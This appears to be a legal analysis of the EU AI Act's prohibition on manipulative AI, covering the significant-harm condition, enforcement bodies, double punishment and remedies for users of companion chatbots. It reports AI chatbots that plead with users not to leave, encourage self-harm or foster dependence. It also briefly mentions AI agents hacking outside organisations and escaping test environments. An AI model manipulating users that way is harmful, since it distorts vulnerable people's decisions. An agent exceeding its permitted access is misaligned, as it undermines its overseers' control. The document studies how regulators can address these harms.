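Covert influence can still be harmful in some settings. Hidden steering worked on the book buyers, probably because they had asked for advice and had no firm view. People hold their political views more firmly, and economic policy may not come up often in everyday chats. A companion app that pleads with users to stay whenever they say goodbye has far more opportunities to influence them.

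Measuring opinions is also an imperfect substitute for measuring decisions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the researchers who tested the debaters, found that a system's effect on attitudes need not match its effect on behaviour. An authority should therefore count purchases, renewals and cancellations wherever it can.

Whether an effect lasts matters less for purchases than for beliefs. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect on opinions remained after a month. In the later contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 points after five to ten months. A customer who signs a one-year contract is bound by it even if she changes her mind the next morning. A trial should still follow both groups for several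 months, because some of the 120 extra subscribers might have joined later anyway, and others may cancel within days.

No such trial can show whether a system does significant harm, because ethics rules prevent researchers from seriously harming participants. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this constraint, which is why their participants risked only small bonuses.

Results also go out of date. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between five leading models in how well they sold books, which suggests the ability is widespread. But Costello and colleagues found that one model almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, while others complied. An update could therefore add or remove manipulative behaviour, and a trial of one version would be weak evidence about the next.

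A provider with millions of users could solve this by permanently giving a small random group the neutral goodbye. It could then compare each new version with that group, on real customers and at almost no cost. An authority that suspected manipulation could ask for both groups' subscription figures instead of running its own experiment.

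## How can significant harm be shown, when consumer law never asked for it?

An authority that relies on the UCPD does not have to show that a guilt appeal caused the subscribers any loss. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to let their courts or authorities stop unfair practices "even without proof of actual loss or damage". The directive protects the consumer's decision itself, so a customer who buys good headphones at a fair price because of a fake countdown timer has still suffered the wrong the directive aims to prevent.

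The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* acknowledge that consumer law has no counterpart to the AI Act's condition of significant harm, so authorities will have to look elsewhere for precedents.

### Where the condition came from

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act required physical or psychological harm and did not mention economic harm. Its explanatory memorandum left other manipulation of adults to existing data protection, consumer and digital services law. Recital 29 of the final Act keeps part of this division by noting that unfair commercial practices that cause consumers economic harm are prohibited whether or not they involve AI.

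| Text | Harm required | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Physical or psychological | "likely" |
| Council position, December 2022 | Physical or psychological | "reasonably likely" |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | "Significant harm" of any kind | "likely" |
| Final Act, 2024 | "Significant harm" of any kind | "reasonably likely" |

The Council, which represents the member states, focused on who needed protection and extended the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities to people in a difficult social or economic situation (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). Parliament's amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, expanded the harms covered to include harm to groups and harm that accumulates over time. The Future of Privacy Forum says Parliament also added financial harm.

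The negotiators covered more kinds of harm but required the harm to be more serious. A chatbot that cheats a man out of his savings would have fallen outside the 2021 proposal unless he also suffered psychologically, but the final Act covers it. A few weeks of mild anxiety caused by a chatbot might have met the 2021 condition but would probably not be significant enough under the final Act.

The harm condition probably also makes up for the ban's wide scope, which extends beyond commerce. Without it, the ban could cover a company that sends its staff fake phishing emails as training, or a therapeutic chatbot that uses hidden cues to help people stop smoking. The European Commission considers both lawful because neither is likely to cause significant harm.

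### What counts as significant

The Act does not define significant harm. Recital 29 gives "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical health, psychological health or financial interests as the main case. The European Commission counts death, injury and property damage as harms, as well as financial exclusion and economic instability. It also expects harms to combine. For example, an addictive app may make users anxious, and the anxiety may disrupt their sleep and damage their health.

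For the degree of harm, the Commission suggests that authorities consider:

- how severe the harm is, with "objective and observable effects";
- the context, including the person's existing state and the cumulative effect of several actions;
- how intense the harm is and how many people it affects;
- whether those people are vulnerable, because a lesser harm may be significant for a child;
- how long the harm lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

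Bruises and temporary discomfort do not normally count as significant harm, but frequent short-term effects may. When the evidence is uncertain, the Commission recommends a precautionary approach for vulnerable groups.

The Commission derives these factors by analogy from two environmental law judgments on the protection of natural habitats. In *Sweetman* (2013), a planned road near Galway would have permanently destroyed about 1.5 of a site's 270 hectares of limestone pavement. The Court of Justice held that the lasting loss of even part of such a rare habitat counted as an adverse effect on the site. The judgment supports giving a lot of weight to irreversible harm, however small its extent.

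But the authority is in a weaker position than this comparison suggests. A developer who wants to build in a protected habitat must show beyond reasonable doubt that the project won't damage it before getting permission. An AI provider needs no permission to launch a chatbot, so the authority has to prove its case afterwards.

### How likely, and for whom?

The European Commission wants authorities to judge the causal link between technique, behaviour and harm by objective criteria, including scientific ones. It also wants them to consider the provider's precautions. Harm does not count if it comes from outside causes, such as a depression that began in a user's private life and that the system could not have detected.

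The Act does not make clear whether harm must be "reasonably likely" for an individual user or across all users. Suppose a manipulative chatbot has ten million users, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being seriously injured by it. No individual user is likely to be harmed, but about ten will be. If authorities assess each user separately, the ban would not apply, but if they assess all users together, almost any flaw in a very popular product becomes likely to harm someone.

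One of the Commission's examples supports looking at all users. A wellbeing chatbot that urges people to exercise without rest or water falls under the ban if "certain users" can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and become seriously ill. The Commission also emphasises precautions, so providers would not be liable for every rare accident. A provider that tested for such advice and blocked it where possible would have a defence, even if some risk remained.

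### The American test for unfairness

The closest precedent for a harm condition is Section 45(n) of Title 15 of the US Code, which dates from 1994. Under it, the FTC may declare a practice unfair only if the practice causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury" to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Congress had a worry similar to the one behind the European condition. In the late 1970s the FTC tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children as unfair, and Congress and much of the press thought the agency had gone too far. In 1980 the FTC adopted a narrower test based on injury, which Congress later wrote into the statute.

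*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) shows how the test works. Neovi ran Qchex, a website where customers could create and send cheques, and it did little to check that they controlled the bank accounts they named. Fraudsters exploited this. Over about six years, Neovi froze more than 13,000 accounts for fraud. Users had drawn roughly 155,000 cheques from those accounts, worth over $400 million.

The federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld a judgment against Neovi that the FTC had won without a trial. It accepted that a practice can cause substantial injury by doing a small harm to many people. Some victims would never have noticed the withdrawals, and the time and effort others spent getting their money back also counted as injury. The court held Neovi responsible even though other people had committed the fraud.

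The cheques averaged about $2,600, so an earlier case, *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC* (1988), is a better example of small losses adding up. Orkin, a pest-control company, raised the yearly fee on some 207,000 contracts that had promised a fixed price. The increase brought in over $7 million, or roughly $34 per contract, and another appeals court held that this harm was substantial.

American law differs from the AI Act in two ways that limit the comparison. The FTC must prove injury when it alleges unfairness but not when it acts against a material lie, whereas the AI Act requires significant harm even when a chatbot lies. The FTC's 1980 statement also said that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough, whereas the AI Act expressly covers psychological harm. The American cases are therefore good guidance on financial harm but of little use on emotional dependence.

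### Do many small harms add up?

Suppose a companion app shows a guilt appeal to five million users who try to leave, and the appeal raises subscriptions by 1.2 percentage points, as in the worked trial. That produces 60,000 extra subscribers, who together pay €3.6 million a year at €60 each. They receive a service in return, so their loss is smaller than what they pay, but the FTC would have a good argument that the total injury is substantial.

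Under the AI Act the answer is less clear. Article 5(1)(a) covers significant harm to a "group of persons", and an authority could argue that 60,000 subscribers are a group that has lost millions. The European Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also insists that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant in each case", which weakens that argument.

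The two statements are compatible if the number of people affected can make harm significant when each person's harm is already fairly serious, but not when each loss is trivial. For money, this seems to me the better reading. Consumer law already deals with the €60 subscription, and the heaviest fines in the Act should require something worse. The words "group of persons" still serve a purpose on this reading, because some harms fall on a group as such, as when a fake video of one person stirs up hatred against everyone of the same ethnic origin.

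Small harms to one person over time are easier to add up, because Recital 29 expressly includes harm that accumulates. A user who spends €15 a week on gifts for an AI companion will have spent almost €4,000 after five years. An authority should therefore look at the total a customer has paid.

The recital's list of harms is open, but it does not mention lost time. In De Freitas's experiment, the most effective farewell message kept people about 80 seconds longer than a neutral one. Even if it worked that well every day, which nobody has tested, a user would lose about eight hours a year, which is hardly significant harm. Lost time will usually count as significant harm through its consequences, as in the Commission's example of a game that keeps children playing until their sleep, health and schoolwork suffer.

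The European Commission's guidelines leave it unclear whether dependence is itself a harm. They mostly describe emotional dependence in adults as leading to something worse, such as suicidal behaviour, but they list dependency on the service among the psychological harms to children.

Distorted political views are the hardest effect to classify as significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that automated political targeting can have a "significant effect" on citizens under EU data protection law without doing significant harm under the AI Act. The Commission accepts that manipulation can impair how people form opinions, but the harms in its examples are consequences of this, such as polarisation or violence. The ban also requires a changed decision. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman's *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed extending it to the manipulation of preferences, but the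 final text still refers to behaviour. If a chatbot deceives people into voting differently and nothing else happens to them, an authority would have to argue that the vote itself is the harm, and I doubt a court would agree.

### Does the condition empty the ban?

The best-known criticism of the harm requirement predates the final text. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called the requirement a source of loopholes and suggested that a cynic might see the ban's value as mainly rhetorical. In their view, harm can build up without any single event serious enough to prove. They pointed out that the law on violence between partners increasingly focuses on the underlying pattern rather than single incidents. They also objected that the draft ignored harm to collectives.

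Parliament's additions on groups and accumulated harm answer part of this question, but proof remains a problem. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) predicts that significant harm from chatbots will be difficult to prove, although it sees accumulated harm as a possible route to a ban. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) objects that the high threshold leaves out AI answers that are accurate but misleading. That objection is fair, but the paper reads the ban too narrowly, as covering only subliminal manipulation.

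A deeper objection is that manipulation wrongs people regardless of the outcome. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process, when a system tries to get around someone's judgment, from harmful outcomes. They argue that developers should assess and reduce manipulation attempts whatever their impact. The UCPD is closer to this view.

The better defence of the harm condition is that it reserves very large fines for serious cases, in a ban that reaches far beyond commerce. Defenders' argument that it keeps ordinary advertising lawful is weaker, because Recital 29 already protects legitimate advertising and honest advertisements do not use manipulative or deceptive techniques. The UCPD has also applied without a harm condition since 2007, and advertising has survived.

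Still, a ban can work without a harm condition. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, that have no such condition because the legislators regarded the material itself as seriously harmful. Manipulation is harder to treat this way, since it is sometimes harmless or even good for people. Carroll and colleagues note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that a paternalistic nudge might count as beneficial manipulation.

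### Proving lost money, self-harm and dependence

Financial loss is the easiest harm to document, because bank statements and invoices show who paid what, and the chatbot's messages often show why. It is harder to decide when a loss is significant. A loss of €2,000 may be trivial for a wealthy investor and ruinous for someone living on a small pension. The European Commission mentions lost savings and increased debt, which suggests comparing the loss with what the person had. An authority should also subtract the value of what the customer received, such as the cover from an overpriced insurance policy. A later refund should not erase the harm, for the reason the court gave in *Neovi*.

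Self-harm is clearly severe, so the dispute is about what caused it. The parents of a sixteen-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he took his own life. They alleged that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him. OpenAI answered that he had been at risk for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even a complete transcript cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot.

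Counting deaths does not show significant harm either. About ten in every 100,000 people in the EU take their own lives each year, so among 50 million chatbot users one would expect roughly 5,000 suicides a year even if the chatbot had no effect.

The AI Act makes this problem much smaller, because the authority has to prove that harm is reasonably likely, not that the chatbot caused a particular death. The European Commission considers that systems encouraging self-harm reach the threshold of significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists chatbots that promote self-harm as an example of the ban. Testers posing as distressed users could show that a chatbot does this repeatedly, without waiting for a victim. They would still need to show a manipulative or deceptive technique, such as discouraging the user from talking to his family.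 A factual answer to a dangerous question may be reckless, but it is not obviously manipulation. A provider could not easily blame a user's existing depression if the user had told the chatbot about it.

Dependence is the hardest of the three to prove because the harm is hard to define. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition in which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. They warn against using her state before the action as the baseline, since people also change without being manipulated. A lonely man who talks to an app for four hours a night may be lonelier than he was last year, but he might have been even lonelier without it.

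Research has not settled whether using chatbots makes people lonelier or more dependent on them. In a trial published in 2025, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Much of the evidence the Commission cites on dependence has similar limits, including an analysis of posts by users of the companion app Replika. These posts can show that dependence occurs, but not how often or whether the app's design caused it.

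A provider could produce better evidence, without exposing anyone to a new risk, by permanently giving a random group of users the neutral goodbye. If the rest used the app more at night, failed more often when they tried to quit and saw less of their friends, the authority would have evidence that the pleading caused harm.

It would also need to distinguish dependence from enthusiasm. One model is the World Health Organization's diagnosis of gaming disorder, which requires impaired control over gaming, priority over other activities and continued play despite negative consequences, normally for at least a year. Another is English criminal law, which since 2015 has punished coercive control between partners if it causes the victim serious distress with a substantial adverse effect on daily life. Prosecutors can prove this from a long series of small acts, much as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius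 wanted for AI.

An authority would do best to start with cases involving children, because the Commission already counts their dependency as a harm in itself and Article 5(1)(b) requires less proof of distortion.

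## Which authorities enforce the ban, and what have they done with it so far?

A mother who thinks a companion app has made her son dependent can complain to an authority. Under the AI Act, the right authority depends largely on who developed the model behind the app, and hardly at all on what the app did to him.

### Who acts against whom

Three types of authority have shared enforcement of the AI Act's prohibitions since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office handles systems that run on their provider's own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. National market surveillance authorities handle other systems, such as a companion app that a small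 company has built on a licensed model. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles systems that the EU's own institutions use.

Consumer and data protection authorities keep the powers they already had, so a single product can have three supervisors.

| Product | AI Act's manipulation ban | Consumer law | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer's own chatbot | AI Office | National consumer authority | National data protection authority |
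| A small company's companion app on a licensed model | National market surveillance authority | National consumer authority | National data protection authority |
| A shopping assistant inside a very large platform | AI Office | National consumer authority | National data protection authority |
| An EU agency's information chatbot | European Data Protection Supervisor | None, because the agency is not selling anything | European Data Protection Supervisor |

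In Germany, consumer associations and competitors do most of the work in the consumer-law column by suing in the civil courts.

In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the American company Luka €5 million over its companion app Replika. It objected that Luka had no valid legal basis for processing users' data, had published an inadequate privacy notice and did not check users' ages. The Garante did not have to prove that Replika had influenced anyone's decisions.

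The AI Office has a second way to deal with manipulation by the most advanced models. Their providers must address large-scale risks, and the European Commission lists harmful manipulation among them. A provider that neglected this duty could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. That is less than half the maximum for breaching Article 5, but the AI Office would not have to show that any user's decision had changed.

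National authorities can have an effect beyond their own country. If a company does not correct an unlawful system, the authority can restrict or ban it at home and notify the other member states. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, the measure counts as justified if neither another state's authority nor the Commission objects within three months, or within 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. The other authorities then have to restrict the system too. A small country could therefore set the first European precedent on a manipulative chatbot.

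### Missing authorities and small teams

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, the Commission had listed a national contact point for eight of the 27 states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a report for the European Parliament's research service. The list may understate progress, because a state could have chosen its authorities without yet appearing on it. But the Commission wrote in May that states were still designating theirs, and in August it was still reminding them to do so and to provide enough resources.

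The states have also chosen very different authorities. Denmark gave the manipulation ban to its Agency for Digital Government, while Italy's 2025 AI law made the national cybersecurity agency the main market surveillance authority. That agency has far less experience of judging sales techniques than the AGCM, the Italian authority that enforces the UCPD and brought the Wind, Vodafone, Compass Banca and DeepSeek cases.

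The AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that such a small team should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. That is sensible advice for preventing catastrophes, but an office that follows it may take some time to get to chatbots that plead with lonely users. Political pressure could slow it further. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, US President Donald Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price".

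### The record under Article 5

The European Commission must consider each year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared in May. Most of the member states at a meeting a year earlier had seen no need for a change, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that nobody had yet enforced the ban, so there was little to evaluate. Their answers therefore provide almost no evidence of whether the ban works.

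The European Commission also examined 3,791 incidents that an OECD monitoring service had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. About 30% deserved a closer look, and roughly two-thirds of those, some 750, fell under Article 5 or came close enough to warrant an assessment. But the service gathers its summaries mostly from news reports, and many were too short for the Commission to classify. Some of the incidents happened outside Europe.

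On manipulation, the European Commission reached cautious conclusions:

- The most harmful dark patterns and addictive designs already fall under Article 5(1)(a) and (b), and the UCPD and the Digital Services Act may cover the rest.
- Companion and self-help chatbots may fall under the ban if they manipulate users or exploit their vulnerabilities in a harmful way. One member state had asked whether self-help chatbots should count as high-risk, and the Commission wants to collect more evidence first.
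- AI systems that facilitate scams may be covered if they cause significant financial harm. The Commission wants to see how member states interpret that threshold.
- Systems that generate sexual deepfakes are not covered, because they do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour.

The legislators dealt with the last point in July by adding the two new prohibitions. The other points rest on the wording of the Act, since there were no decisions to draw on. The Commission is also unlikely to propose a broader manipulation ban soon, because its method is to look for harmful practices that Article 5 does not cover and other EU law does not adequately address. The existence of the UCPD therefore counts against an amendment on dark patterns, even if consumer authorities rarely use it against AI.

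Denmark started earlier than most, with a supplementary AI act in force since 2 August 2025. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that the act so far deals only with enforcing Article 5. The act, published on Retsinformation, the official Danish legal database, makes the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) responsible for both manipulation prohibitions and several others. In October 2025 the agency published its own guidance on Article 5(1)(a), *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker* (2025). Like the Commission's guidelines, it treats the technique and the distortion of behaviour as separate conditions.

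In September 2026 Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing was among the sectors it inspected. The agency could have been looking there for AI voice agents that manipulate customers, or for call centres that analyse their staff's voices to read their emotions, since it enforces both bans.

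Much everyday deception with AI will not reach the Danish agency. In November, *Ulovligt på flere niveauer* (Juul, 2026) reported that legitimate Danish companies were advertising with AI-generated people and invented customer stories. The Danish Consumer Council, a consumer organisation that cannot impose fines, considered all three examples it saw misleading. Few such advertisements would meet the AI Act's harm condition, but the UCPD's blacklist prohibits fake consumer endorsements.

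The Commission's best-known AI investigation so far concerns hacking, not manipulation. In October 2026, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is still unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

A fine reported as an "AI Act fine" for manipulation may have been imposed under a different law, so it helps to check the legal basis in the authority's decision. Replika sounds like a manipulative product, for example, but the fine over it rests entirely on data protection law.

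### Can a company be fined twice?

Since the AI Act and the UCPD can both apply to the same conduct, a company may face two sets of proceedings. Pappalardo points out that which law is enforced matters to the company because the directive's penalties are lower. A company can also argue that a second fine is unlawful, because Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence. The leading consumer case on this rule is *Volkswagen Group Italia* (2023).

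In August 2016 the AGCM fined Volkswagen and its Italian subsidiary €5 million, then the maximum, for selling diesel cars in Italy with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them, and for advertising these cars as environmentally friendly. In June 2018, while Volkswagen was challenging the fine in court, prosecutors in Braunschweig fined the parent company €1 billion for failing to supervise the staff involved. Only €5 million of this was a penalty, and the rest took away the company's profits from the conduct. The German decision covered 10.7 million cars worldwide, about 700,000 of them in Italy. Volkswagen paid without appealing, then argued that the Italian fine could no longer stand.

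The Court of Justice first considered whether the Italian fine was criminal, since Article 50 covers only criminal penalties. Italian law classifies the fine as administrative, but the Court looked at its purpose and severity. It held that a consumer-law fine is criminal if it is meant to punish and is severe, and that a fine with a maximum of €5 million can be severe enough.

It then held that the rule protects a company even if the other conviction came after the fine, provided the conviction became final before the fine did.

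The rule applies only if the same company is punished for identical facts, whatever the legal name of the offence. The Court pointed out that failing to supervise staff in Germany is different conduct from advertising cars in Italy, but left the Italian judges to decide whether the facts were identical.

A second punishment for identical facts can be lawful, but only if clear rules let the company foresee it, the authorities coordinate their proceedings and conduct them close together in time, and the combined penalties are proportionate. The Braunschweig prosecutors had contacted Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, but the AGCM did not take part.

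#### The same rule applied to a companion app

Suppose the AGCM fines the provider of a companion app €2 million for sending Italian users pleading messages when they try to cancel. The company pays, so the decision becomes final. The cybersecurity agency then opens an AI Act case about the same messages to the same users. Both fines would probably count as criminal, and the company could argue that the first bars the second.

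The agency would have a good argument for a second punishment if its case concerned different facts, such as conversations in which the app encouraged self-harm. It could also fine a different company, for example the American parent if the AGCM had fined only the Italian subsidiary. Otherwise it would have to justify punishing the same company twice for the same conduct.

Two competition cases from 2022 show what that justification involves. In *bpost*, the Court accepted that a postal regulator and a competition authority could both punish a Belgian postal company, if they coordinated, because their laws had different aims. In *Nordzucker*, it did not accept this for two competition authorities enforcing the same ban on cartels. A company would argue its case is like *Nordzucker*, because both laws protect people from manipulated decisions. The agency would reply that the AI Act also punishes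 the harm, and that Recital 29 describes the two laws as complementary. The agency probably has the better argument, since the harm condition is the main difference between the two bans, but the Court has not decided the point.

Article 99(7) of the AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring an authority that sets a fine to consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct under other laws. This helps keep the total proportionate, but it does not require authorities to communicate with each other, and poor communication was one of the difficulties in the Volkswagen case. The AGCM and the agency should therefore exchange files early and agree on which of them will impose the fine.

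Without that agreement, a company that expects a large AI Act fine has an incentive to accept a small consumer-law fine quickly and then use it to block the larger one. The rule doesn't stop one authority from fining a company and another from ordering changes, because an order to remove a feature is not usually a punishment. Commitments like DeepSeek's probably wouldn't block a later fine either, because the AGCM closed that case without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

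A Danish fine for messages to Danish users should not prevent an Italian fine for messages to Italian users, because the facts are different. But if the Danish authority had based its fine on users across the EU, the company could object to the Italian fine.

### Fines, commitments, refunds and collective actions

A fine is only one possible outcome, and other remedies often help customers more. The table compares what each remedy requires.

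| Remedy | Who seeks it | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-law fine | Consumer authority | An unfair practice and, unless it is blacklisted, a likely effect on decisions |
| AI Act fine | National authority or AI Office | A prohibited technique, distorted behaviour and at least likely significant harm; possibly fault |
| Binding commitments | Authority and company together | Nothing formally, but the case must worry the company |
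| Collective action to stop a practice | Consumer organisation | An infringement, but no actual loss, intent or negligence |
| Collective action for money | Consumer organisation | An infringement, losses and the link between them |
| Individual refund | Customer | An unfair practice that harmed this customer |

Consumer-law fines are the easiest to justify but can be too small to deter. Since 2022, national law has had to set maximum fines of at least 4% of a company's turnover in the states concerned, but only for coordinated cross-border cases. A company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover, €1 billion of it in those states, could face a fine of €40 million under consumer law and €700 million under the AI Act. Actual fines are often far lower. The guilt appeal that brought a companion app 60,000 extra subscribers would earn the app €3.6 million a year. A fine of €1,125,000, the same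 as the Dutch fine on Epic, would cost the app less than four months of that revenue.

Commitments are quicker and can include money for customers. EU rules on cooperation between consumer authorities let those authorities accept a trader's promise to stop a practice and, if the trader offers it, to compensate the people affected. The AI Act likewise lets the Commission make commitments binding when a provider of one of the most advanced models offers to reduce a systemic risk. The drawback is that the authority doesn't establish an infringement. This matters to customers who want to sue later, because the EU's directive on collective actions lets both sides use an authority's final finding of an infringement as evidence. A company that offers commitments thus avoids both the fine and a finding that its customers could use as evidence.

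#### Collective actions

The Representative Actions Directive, which member states have applied since June 2023, lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many consumers. The AI Act is among the laws they can enforce this way, so an organisation could ask a court to stop a manipulative chatbot without waiting for an authority to act. The organisation would have to prove an infringement of Article 5, including that significant harm is at least reasonably likely, but not that any consumer has suffered a loss.

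The organisation would also not have to prove the trader's intent or negligence, which bears on the dispute over the word "purposefully". If the ban itself required intent, the organisation would have to prove under the AI Act what the directive exempts it from proving. A company could plausibly answer that the directive only removes intent as an extra condition for the court order and does not change the definition of the offence. The conflict is still a modest argument for the Commission's reading, which does not require intent.

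Claims for money are harder, because the organisation has to link the practice to people's losses, and how difficult that is depends on the practice. In a 2020 Volkswagen case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted from general experience that buyers would not have bought cars that the authorities might take off the road, so an individual owner could get most of the price back. In Italy, where the bar on double punishment does not affect compensation, the consumer organisation Altroconsumo won about €3,300 from Volkswagen for each of some 63,000 owners in 2021. An appeal court cut the awards sharply, and the parties settled in 2024 for more than €50 million.

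Subscribers have a harder case to make against a guilt appeal. In the worked trial, the appeal caused at least 120 of the 520 subscriptions, but a court that required each subscriber to prove her own case would award nothing. Refunding all 520 would take €31,200 from the company, although the appeal earned it only €7,200. The court could also award every subscriber 23% of the €60 price, about €13.85 each, for a total of €7,200. French courts already do something similar when they compensate people for a lost chance, but the directive leaves such questions to national law. An authority can avoid the problem by accepting the company's commitment to refund anyone who asks, since the company can agree to pay people who could not have proved their claims.

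Since 2022, customers have had a right to remedies for unfair commercial practices, including compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract, but few will go to court over €60. The AI Act lets people complain to an authority but does not itself give them a right to compensation.

People who suffer serious harm will soon also be able to claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health, but not money lost on a bad purchase. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. But a court must presume the defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. If courts accept Article 5 as such a rule, an authority's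 decision that a chatbot manipulated users into harming themselves would also make it much easier for those users' families to claim.

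## Which form of rule would make the ban enforceable: a general test, a presumption or a list?

Authorities have had their easiest cases where the law named the forbidden conduct. The Dutch ACM used dated recordings to prove that Fortnite's countdown timers were false, but it needed a dozen disputed studies to argue that the shop as a whole rushed children. Legislators could likewise draft the ban on manipulative AI as a list of tactics that no chatbot may use. They could also keep a general test but make it easier to meet, for instance by letting an authority presume an effect unless the provider disproves it.

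### The prize that cost a stamp

*Purely Creative* (2012) best shows the strength of a list. Several British companies sent people letters and scratch cards saying they had won a prize. To find out what it was, recipients could ring a premium-rate number, send a text message or write in, though the mailings gave the postal option less prominence. One prize was a Mediterranean cruise, for which two couples would have had to pay £399 a head in supplements, port fees and other extras. The Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer authority, took the companies to court, and the Court of Justice had to decide whether even a trivial cost, such as a stamp, made such a prize unlawful.

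The UCPD's blacklist prohibits giving consumers the false impression that they have won a prize if claiming it costs them money. The Court held that any cost is enough, even if the trader receives none of it and even if the winner could have claimed the prize for free. Weighing the cost against the value of the prize would have required the case-by-case assessment that the list exists to avoid.

The judges understood that the practice was manipulative, observing that it exploits the psychological effect of announcing a win to get people to make choices that are not always rational. But the Office of Fair Trading did not have to prove this effect on anyone who rang the number, because the legislators had already decided that the technique was unfair.

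A rule this strict also catches some harmless conduct. A company breaks it by giving away a real car if the winner has to pay the postage on a form. The Court accepted this for the sake of certainty, which makes sense for prize mailings because honest companies can easily pay the postage themselves.

### What the blacklist misses

The blacklist already bans one guilt appeal, in which traders tell consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. A companion app that tells a lonely man it will have no one if he leaves does much the same thing, but software has no livelihood, so the entry doesn't apply. Similarly, the blacklist bans sellers who visit people at home from ignoring a request to leave, but that entry covers only personal visits, not apps.

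Such gaps last a long time because only the EU legislators can fill them. They added fake consumer reviews in 2019, fourteen years after the directive, and the rule applied from 2022. Member states cannot fill the gaps sooner on their own. Belgium prohibited most offers that tied one product to another. In *VTB-VAB* (2009), which concerned free breakdown assistance for drivers who filled up at Total, the Court of Justice ruled against that ban because such offers were not on the blacklist. A country that wanted its consumer law to ban pleading chatbots outright would face the same objection.

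### Britain's rule on missing information

A law can also remove the need to prove an effect without listing every trick. Under Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules have applied since April 2025, the authority normally has to show that a practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision. But if a trader leaves material information out of an "invitation to purchase", roughly an offer that describes a product and gives its price, the omission is unfair without that proof.

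If a chatbot offers a subscription for €5 a month and doesn't mention a compulsory joining fee, the British authority needs little more than the transcript. Under the UCPD, it would also have to argue that the fee would have mattered to the average consumer. That is rarely difficult, but the company can contest it.

The rule works because legislators can list the facts every buyer needs, such as the total price and the seller's identity. They cannot make a similar list for emotional pressure, because a plea may mention no price and leave out no fact.

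### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the UCPD, a directive, with a regulation, which would apply directly and need no national versions. It would keep the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the existing blacklist, so most of the case law should remain useful.

According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the more important reason for the change is that the Commission wants to pursue some infringements itself, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly. In cases that affect consumers across much of the EU, it could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. National authorities would keep the current 4% rule for coordinated cases.

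The 6% figure would also weaken the best defence of the AI Act's harm condition, which is that the condition reserves very large fines for serious cases. If the proposal passes, the Commission could impose fines nearly as large for commercial manipulation without proving any harm.

The table shows the provisions that matter most for manipulative AI.

| Provision | What it covers | What an authority would have to show |
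|---|---|---|
| Article 10(1) | Online interfaces that deceive, manipulate or otherwise distort consumers' behaviour | That this effect is likely |
| Annex I, Part III | Ten blacklisted dark patterns | That the trader used one |
| Article 17 | Features that encourage compulsive use | That the feature falls under the article and users cannot switch it off |
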